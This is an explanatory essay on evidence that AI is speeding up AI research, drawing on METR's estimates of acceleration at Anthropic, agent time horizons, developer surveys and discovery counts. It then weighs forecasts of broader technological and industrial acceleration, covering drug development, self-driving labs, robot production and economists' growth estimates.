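
A Claude model judged how much Claude had done, so outsiders have reason to want the grading checked. The index also doesn't measure how much the 26% matters. During the same months, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. So most of the tasks that Claude leads probably don't determine how good the next model will be.

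OpenAI's count of agent workdays doesn't measure the pace of discovery, since an agent that spends three days on a failed experiment adds three workdays even if no one learns anything from it.

### Longer and longer tasks

METR's time horizons allow a comparison between companies. METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

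That pace multiplies the time horizon by ten every year. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which multiplies it by less than four a year.

The individual figures are rough. Early in 2026 METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests contained few very long tasks, METR had often guessed how long these would take a person, and the best models were close to solving the whole set. METR has since changed the tasks, so we can't calculate a growth rate from the 12 hours and the later 27.

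These tasks also have answers that a computer can check, which makes them easier than much real work. According to METR's *Notes*, when recent AI agents wrote code changes that passed a standard set of automatic tests, people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of them. A change can pass its tests and still be hard to read or fit badly with the rest of the program.

### Eight times as much code

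Reports of how much of Anthropic's code AI writes range from 80% (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) to more than 90% (The Decoder). Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

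METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much more research this implies. The simplest version of the calculation is

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The 8 is the increase in code, and the 0.5 comes from a guess that researchers used to spend half their time coding. In this model, doubling the code raises research output by about 41% if nothing else changes.

The estimated rise in total output stays close to 2.8-fold even if code is a poor substitute for the rest of a researcher's work. In that case researchers would spend the time they saved on coding on other work, so they would produce eight times the code only if AI had made coding more than twenty times faster. That speed-up would free enough time to raise total output by about the same 2.8-fold.

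The calculation is more sensitive to whether the new code is as useful as the old. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If AI inflates Anthropic's code by the same factor, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the gain in research output is about twofold. Some of the code is also for things nobody would have bothered to build by hand, such as an interactive map of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree.

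Outside the AI companies, much of the extra code has not turned into finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

The delay probably comes after the coding, when people review the changes and decide what is worth releasing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, but the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which doesn't fit poor code as the explanation. The Next Web reports that human review also became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more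 code.

### What people believe about their own speed

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early-2025 trial, METR had 16 open-source developers work on real tasks from their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

That result is poor evidence that AI slows programmers down today, because it concerns much weaker models and Kwa attributes part of it to the developers' inexperience with AI. By 2026 developers disliked working without AI so much that METR could not measure the effect with a trial. The developers' mistake in the earlier study is still a reason to distrust surveys.

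Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. The median worker reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. For example, using AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two weeks is a huge gain in speed, but a tiny gain in value if the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

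Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

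Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on a staff survey to support its conclusions about the risks of automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and did not think it adequately supported those conclusions, because the survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of the work itself.

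### Two years of progress in one

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies less on impressions. According to Bot Mutiny's detailed summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They studied data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that such details had until then come mainly from the AI companies.

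The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. At that rate, Anthropic would make nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year.

The result depends on where one puts the break. In April Anthropic had tried two places with the data it had then. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate of increase went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. Moving the break to Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months later, gave a change from 15.7 to 67.4, or more than four times as fast. The later break left very few models for fitting the second line, so one strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, could make that line much steeper.

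By October there was more data, but the uncertainty was still large:

- The 95% confidence interval for the main estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- If METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4.

METR suggests the last figure may have arisen because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR thought a doubling likely but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

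Much of the evidence for a lasting change in the rate of progress comes from models the public can't use. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue this from public models alone.

The index also covers only tasks with clear goals, and Anthropic's models are close to the top score on many of its benchmarks. Twice as many points in a year therefore does not necessarily mean twice as much improvement in the work people care about.

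### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If so, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old pace, rather than 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

Better training methods can speed up progress even if people invent them. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The fourth, in which models get only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

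In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd doubted that AI had helped researchers enough to explain the jump to Mythos Preview. Only one of 18 researchers in an Anthropic survey thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level research scientist. Todd was discussing the spring of 2026, and METR's 80% figure refers to the autumn, so both could be right.

Doubling the pace of progress would take a very large gain in researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) makes a rough estimate by supposing that software and computing had each supplied half of the earlier progress. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

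But software research needs computing power as well as labour. If both matter equally, the pace of research grows with the square root of labour, so making research two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because several months of faster progress have already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about 12 times.

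That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because people tend to overrate their own gains. The tenfold figure also depends heavily on its assumptions. Kwa cites a formula in which doubling the speed of research takes only about 3.5 times the labour. That formula gives labour slightly more weight, treats the doubling as a gain in research alone, and leaves out the fact that new ideas get harder to find.

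METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are largely secret. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. METR accepted no payment, but it disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a team member, who declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

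*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what a public report can leave out. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

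Anthropic uses a factor of two as a warning threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "about two" would have been more informative than "not yet two."

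The published evidence makes a substantial acceleration at Anthropic likely. Outsiders have much less reason to be confident in the 80% figure, because they have little evidence for it beyond METR's word.

### Security flaws, proofs and records

If machines are speeding up research in general, public discoveries should be coming faster too. On 14 August 2026 METR published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush gathered counts of discoveries over many years and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. They counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI, because people don't always say how they found something.

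The clearest change was in security vulnerabilities, software flaws that attackers can use. The last column compares the 2026 pace with 2025's.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Change in yearly pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts connections | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times |
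| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5 times |

AI accounts for most of the increase in disclosed flaws in cURL and OpenSSL. Few of the reports on Firefox and Microsoft products mention AI, so some of the rise may come from people searching harder. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws rose by 45% on the previous six months, while the number that attackers are known to use rose by only 10%. The pace of discovery may fall again once people have found the flaws that have built up in old code over decades.

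METR found that research in mathematics had probably sped up, but the change was hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, in July 2026, up from 377 in January. But AI makes papers easier to write, so more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. A better test is how fast mathematicians solve open problems from lists drawn up in advance. By August, AI had helped solve three such problems in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a transformation made of polynomials can be reversed. Levent Alpöge and the model Claude Fable found a counterexample to it. Cunningham and Rush called the three solutions weak evidence, since the number is small.

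Solutions to the longer list of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős showed a clearer rise in 2026, when the number credited to AI also grew sharply. But solutions had already become more frequent in 2024, for reasons METR couldn't explain.

### Seven records that did not speed up

METR also tracked seven records in optimisation, where researchers try to do a fixed task faster or better. None showed a clear change in the pace of improvement.

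| Record | Recent progress by August 2026 | AI's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (nanoGPT) | Steady since September 2025, after little progress earlier that year | Five contributions, a fairly small share of the total |
| Training an image classifier (CIFAR-10) | The newest record cut the time by 23%, from 2.59 seconds | Set the newest record |
| Compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 | None |
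| Gurobi, a program for planning and scheduling problems | 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in four yearly releases | None |
| Best solutions to a public library of similar problems | Largest gains in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
| The chess program Stockfish | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | One speed-up of 0.6% |
| Theoretical speed limit for multiplying matrices | Exponent down from 2.3737 to 2.3713 in six steps after 2010 | None |

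The first two rows are the most relevant to a research feedback loop because they measure how efficiently people can train neural networks. They are natural places to look for signs that AI is making such improvements much easier to find. The language-model record has changed since September 2025 in a way that could reflect unreported AI use, but METR found it hard to call the change an acceleration.

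Cunningham and Rush offer several explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to look for security flaws than on using it to beat these records. Optimisation may be harder for AI. The companies may also be making such discoveries without publishing them, which is plausible because an efficient training method is worth a great deal when rivals don't have it. Anthropic has also limited the help that one of its public models, Fable 5, gives with developing leading language models, so outsiders may not be getting the best help available.

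Secrecy would explain why the flat public records differ from METR's later findings inside Anthropic. But the improvements companies have announced are modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up one step in training the company's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. OpenAI said that work by its GPT-5.6 Sol model made generating text more than 15% more efficient. A company would need many gains of this size to double its pace.

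### What changed in the autumn

The case for acceleration in mathematics became much stronger within three months. In November 2026 mathematicians used AI to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. The problem was on three of the lists METR had checked, including the seven Millennium Prize Problems, only one of which had been solved before.

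On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem is an algebraic counterpart of the famous P versus NP question and had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. They show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with versions that a computer can check.

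On 6 October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute Fourier transforms and multiply large whole numbers in very slightly fewer steps than earlier methods, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and since the 1960s the standard method has taken about *n* log *n* steps for a signal with *n* points. The mathematician David Harvey wrote in a note that month that experts had widely believed *n* log *n* to be the best possible for multiplication.

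On 24 November OpenAI settled how many steps the Fourier transform needs in the standard theoretical model, which builds the calculation from simple linear steps. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Andreas Maier, December 2026) gives the number for n points as about n times the square root of log n. For a million points, log n is about 20 (counting in powers of two) and its square root is about 4.5, so the new formula gives less than a quarter as many steps as the old one, n log n. Such formulas leave out constant factors, though, and a method with a large constant factor can be slower than the old one at any size people use.

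These results count against METR's finding that optimisation had not accelerated, because people had spent decades looking for better algorithms for these two tasks. They don't overturn it, because neither task is among the seven records and a better formula doesn't by itself make any program faster. They also do very little to advance AI. Training a language model is mostly multiplying tables of fairly short numbers, which these algorithms don't speed up. VP ≠ VNP rules out a fast method rather than providing one.

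Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that machines could have original ideas. A year later, AI was settling questions that the best mathematicians had failed to answer for generations, which makes it hard to maintain that it only recombines what people know.

### Proofs and ordinary research

Models from the same autumn did much worse at some ordinary research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index.

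On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They chose their own work over better work by people. But two Claude models matched a paid contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

These tasks lack the quick, reliable checks that help machines in mathematics. No program checks whether a chart is relevant or a report has missed the main finding, and a model that rates its own mediocre draft above a better one can't make that judgement either. Some AI research tasks also lack these checks, such as deciding which of a hundred small gains is worth an expensive test.

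Epoch's test is small and reflects one organisation's standards. An average of 82% is far from failure, and work that a person has to correct can still be very useful to a company. But the test suggests that going from 26% of tasks to all of them would be harder than going from 1% to 26%.

### Which parts of the loop have been observed?

Machines have done a large share of the work of AI research, some of it with little supervision. At Anthropic, AI progress has sped up at the same time. METR's judgement that the machines' work caused most of this speedup is credible, but outsiders can't check it.

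Nobody has yet seen AI research continue without people. Even at Anthropic, Claude did none of the measured tasks entirely alone, and METR's interviewees described only "signs of life" of AI doing important work autonomously. Nobody has yet seen how the loop of AI improving AI behaves with a fixed supply of chips, either.

The least certain part is whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. METR's comparison of one straight line with a steeper one is evidence that progress is faster than it was, but not that it is still getting faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but this is a forecast.

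Cotra points out that, because ideas get harder to find, AI's help to researchers must keep growing to sustain twice the old pace. If Anthropic has really kept up that pace for a year, as the steeper line suggests, its newer models are probably helping more than its older ones did. But a year is short, and a gradual slowdown would be hard to spot in so few scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects very fast progress but warns that the past data are noisy and that small differences in the rate of acceleration lead to very different dates.

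The next year of scores will be a better test. They should rise faster than 1.9 times the old rate if AI progress is speeding itself up, and at about that rate or more slowly if AI has given research one large boost.

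## Would faster AI research speed up the rest of technology?

Drexler, Good and Kurzweil expected machines to speed up technology in general, but most of the recent measurements concern AI itself. AI companies could double the pace of their own progress without any drug or power station arriving sooner. Chan and colleagues take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, but they allow that even AI systems far better than people might not speed up technology much. Running scientific experiments, obtaining special materials and complying with regulations would still take time.

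### Returns to intelligence

The best-known forecast for another science comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

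He reaches this conclusion by asking how much an extra unit of intelligence would help, as economists ask about labour or land. Extra intelligence helps little when something else is scarce, just as extra pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of clever theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei's other limits are the speed at which cells grow and machines get built, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and physics.

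Amodei thinks extra intelligence would help biology a lot. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei concludes that with many more talented researchers, the field could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in a single year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

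The CRISPR example supports him only in part. During those 25 years biologists also had to sequence many viruses, notice that the bacteria carried pieces of them, and show in the laboratory how the system cuts DNA. A genius reading the literature in 1990 would have lacked most of that data.

### One drug, from idea to patient

New medicines also need testing on people. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that clinical trials are the hard part of developing treatments and often take 10 to 15 years. That figure is closer to the usual length of the whole process. In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly gave these typical times, starting once researchers have chosen a target in the body:

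| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Find a molecule that acts on the target | 1 |
| Develop it into a promising lead | 1.5 |
| Refine the lead into a candidate drug | 2 |
| Test the candidate in cells and animals | 1 |
| Phase I trial, mainly for safety | 1.5 |
| Phase II trial, for signs that it works | 2.5 |
| Phase III trial, in a large group of patients | 2.5 |
| Regulator's review and launch | 1.5 |
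| **Total** | **13.5** |

The first three stages are design, and they take 4.5 years. If AI made them instant, the drug would arrive

13.5 ÷ (13.5 − 4.5) = 1.5

times as fast, after nine years instead of 13.5. Any further improvement in the speed of design would make no difference.

Moderna settled the design of its COVID vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of the time in between.

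But AI could increase the number of new drugs without shortening the wait for each one. In Paul and colleagues' figures, only about one in nine drugs that enter Phase I reaches the market, and two-thirds of those that reach Phase II fail there. If better drug design doubled the success rate in Phase II, the same trials would yield about twice as many medicines, even if each still took nine years. Ten times as many good candidates could yield ten times as many medicines, given enough patients, doctors and money to test them. So a country of geniuses might add few new medicines for most of a decade and then add many.

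Amodei expects the trials to get shorter too. He argues they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and detecting such a small benefit takes a very large trial. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that worked ten times as well would need about a hundredth as many. He points to the COVID vaccines, which he says won approval in nine months, and thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for drugs that work very well.

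However, a strong effect reduces the number of patients a trial needs more reliably than it shortens the trial. The vaccine trials finished quickly partly because the virus was so widespread that enough unvaccinated volunteers soon caught it. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease, even if the drug were very good, researchers would have to wait years for untreated people to fall ill, unless they had an early sign of the disease that regulators trusted. Amodei hopes AI will find such signs for ageing, and this may be where extra intelligence would help medicine most.

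Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. It had a candidate in about 18 months, saving around three of the 13.5 years. In *Nature Medicine*, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported a 12-week trial with 71 patients. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is promising, but the trial was small and mainly tested safety. When the results appeared, no regulator had yet approved a drug designed mainly by AI.

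Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase I 80–90% of the time, well above the industry's usual rate. They had passed Phase II about 40% of the time, which is close to the usual rate, though only about ten had reached that phase. On this early evidence, AI is better at designing a safe molecule than at predicting whether it will work as a treatment.

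### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, extends the forecast to technology as a whole. It argues that once AI matches human researchers, a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. A century of progress here means a hundred years of productivity growth at the recent rate of about 1.25% a year, which would multiply the economy's productivity by about 3.5.

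MacAskill and Moorhouse use the standard growth equation with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. That puts *r* at about 0.3, so technology as a whole would not run away under its own power. It would speed up only because the AI workforce kept growing. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort would first have to jump about 21.5-fold. It would then have to grow by 40% a year, instead of the usual 4%, to make up for ideas getting harder to find:

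21.5 × 1.40¹⁰ ≈ 620

This equation gives more than three centuries of progress for the ten-millionfold growth in their conservative scenario. They raise the required growth from about 600-fold to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, but that is still far less than they expect.

They think physical limits would not prevent this, for several reasons. Fast progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could raise the average even if medicine did not advance. Scientists could also learn much more from each experiment if millions of years' worth of thought went into designing it and analysing the results. And in some fields, simulations could replace experiments.

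The argument from averages is the weakest of these. If a decade produced a century's worth of mathematics but no new medicines, it would be strange to call that a century of technological progress. A field that improves very quickly can also become a smaller part of the economy, as farming did, so its gains count for less in the total. The argument from better experiments is stronger, because nobody has had the labour to plan experiments so thoroughly. For the same reason, it is hard to say how much the planning would achieve.

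The forecast also depends on how much a vast workforce can do at once. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative suggested by Phil Trammell, in which each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same amount to the pace of progress. A ten-millionfold increase then makes progress only about 13 times as fast by the end of the decade. The average is about seven times today's pace, or roughly 70 years of progress in the decade, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. They concede the case is no longer clear under this assumption. Nobody has observed a research workforce even a thousand times larger than today's, so there is little evidence about which version is right.

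### What has changed in the laboratory

The protein-folding program AlphaFold made one step in research almost effortless. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for it, calling the result "a billion years of PhD time done in one year." AlphaFold predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, so the figure assumes five years of a student's work for each. Nobody would have spent that long on most of those proteins, so the figure is a poor measure of how far biology advanced. American regulators approved 50 new drugs in 2021, when the first large set of predictions came out, and 50 again in 2024. Even this is weak evidence that AlphaFold hasn't sped up drug development, because at the usual pace a drug begun in 2021 would reach patients around 2034.

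Self-driving laboratories, in which AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out, could remove some of the waiting. In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab in Berkeley had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the results and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. In their view, about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably versions of known compounds that the software had misidentified. The robots worked quickly and around the clock, so the main weakness was now in interpreting the results. Better models may well fix that, because interpretation requires better judgement rather than more laboratory time.

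For science as a whole, the largest study is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. Across 41 million papers in the natural sciences, they found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. AI use was also associated with a fall of about 5% in the range of topics studied. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out that AI may not have caused the individual gains, because ambitious scientists with large teams may have adopted it first.

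The narrowing is a problem if AI draws people towards questions that already have plenty of data, because new fields usually start with little. But the study is a poor guide to machines that choose their own questions, because most of the papers it covers come from years when AI was a tool for analysing data.

Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for a broader speed-up on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. The number of papers a year in its main AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but other fields had grown only slightly faster than before, if at all. Established authors put their names on more papers, mostly because teams had grown, and the increase nearly vanished when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors. Papers contained no more theorems than before. Brand also had AI models check 4,800 proofs. The models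 found, if anything, more errors in proofs from 2025 than in earlier ones. Some were algebra mistakes that a model could have caught before publication.

So in mid-2026 many researchers were apparently not using AI even to check their work. Brand also suggests that scientists have limited attention, that the best models are expensive to run at length, and that some ideas need physical tests. The analysis came out in June 2026, so it may not reflect recent changes, such as the jump in combinatorics papers that METR found that summer. It is still good evidence that the doubling of AI progress inside one company was not matched across the sciences at that point.

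### Forty years to rearrange a factory

A discovery has little effect until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, deciding to adopt them, and diffusion, the slower process in which firms, customs and laws change to fit. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system.

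Narayanan's main example is electricity. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with electric power and kept everything else, which gained them little. The large gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. That took about 40 years and also changed how firms hired and trained people. Narayanan expects AI to need a similar reorganisation, lasting decades, and says it has barely begun.

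Unreliability is one reason firms hold back from using AI agents. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time could always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, and a firm could then give it those tasks. But if it has a 30% chance of failing at any task, it is hard to use unsupervised. Narayanan's team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

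Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that AI able to do any human job would spread more like a wave of skilled workers than like cars or trains. Capable AI could do much of the planning needed to redesign workplaces around it, which electric motors could not do for factories, and new firms could organise themselves around AI from the start. This is a good objection to the figure of 40 years, but it is less effective against laws and safety rules, which machines can't change just by being skilled. It also assumes the reliability that Narayanan's team found missing.

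The example of electricity also concerns how technology is used rather than how it is discovered. Laboratories could produce new technologies ten times as fast while hospitals and factories adopted them at the old pace. Kurzweil's claim about the rate of invention would then be right, but most people would notice much less change than he expected.

### Robots that build robots

Industry could have its own feedback loop. If machines did all the work in factories and mines, they could make more robots, which could build more factories, power stations and chip plants. The extra chips would run more AI researchers. Drexler's assemblers would do this building atom by atom, but ordinary robots might be enough.

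Binder estimates how fast such an economy could grow with no new science. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how quickly the industries could together reproduce themselves if robots replaced the workers. He finds that output could double about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output, and because extra factories are useless without extra workers. Even if half the output went to consumers, the automated economy would double every 20 months.

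The incentive to build such robots would be strong. A $30,000 robot that replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

Getting started would take longer. Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation about four. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, examine the supply chain for humanoid robots. The world made about 16,000 of them in 2025. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer the world now makes went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 a year.

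Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, if demand exploded at the end of 2027. A robot working all week works about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour job. So even 10 million robots a year would add the equivalent of roughly 40 million workers, or about 1% of the world's workforce. But they assume that people run the expansion and that robots don't help build robots, so their figures describe the start of the loop better than its later years.

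*The industrial explosion*, an analysis of the same loop, estimates that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots took over the workers' jobs. But it expects this loop to start later and run more slowly than the one in AI research, because robots improve more slowly than AI software and building a factory takes longer than updating a program.

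Binder's calculation is hard to dismiss if machines can do all the work, because it uses actual purchases by industries. Nearly all the doubt is about whether machines can do all the work. Binder says that current AI systems are not close to doing everything people can, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He argues that a few remaining human tasks would not limit production much at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

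### What economists forecast

Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, expects very little. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that firms would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of all tasks within ten years and save about 14.4% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives the gain in productivity:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

That is 0.66% over the whole decade, or about 1% of GDP once he includes new investment. The investment bank Goldman Sachs assumed in 2023 that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work, and forecast that world GDP would rise 7% over about ten years.

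| Forecast | Size | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 1% of GDP in ten years | A small share of today's tasks |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% of GDP in about ten years | Up to a quarter of today's work |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Productivity up about 3.5-fold in ten years | Nearly all the thinking in research |
| Binder | Physical output doubling about every year | All mental and physical work |

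Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs mainly disagree about how many tasks AI will do. The much larger gap between their estimates and those below them in the table comes from different assumptions about whether machines also add to the supply of researchers and workers. Acemoglu leaves out any transformation of science because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years. Binder objects that this assumes AI stays at its 2023 level, and the progress since then supports him. But the forecasts of explosive growth start only once machines can do nearly everything, so those forecasts and Acemoglu's could both be right, about different decades.

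GDP may also understate an industrial explosion. If robots made goods almost free, people would spend most of their money on whatever stayed scarce, such as land or human company. GDP could then grow much more slowly than the number of houses and machines.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey from August 2025, asked how faster AI progress might change the world. The participants were eight specialists in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters," people with excellent records on other questions. For each extreme outcome, such as world energy use doubling within a single year, the specialists' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to suppose that AI progress had tripled in speed, but the gap between them remained. Superforecasters cited technical and physical barriers and the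 likelihood that people would intervene. The groups also interpreted the tripling differently. The specialists generally took it to mean that AI could do whatever people can, while the superforecasters were split on that.

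## Could people stop or slow the acceleration?

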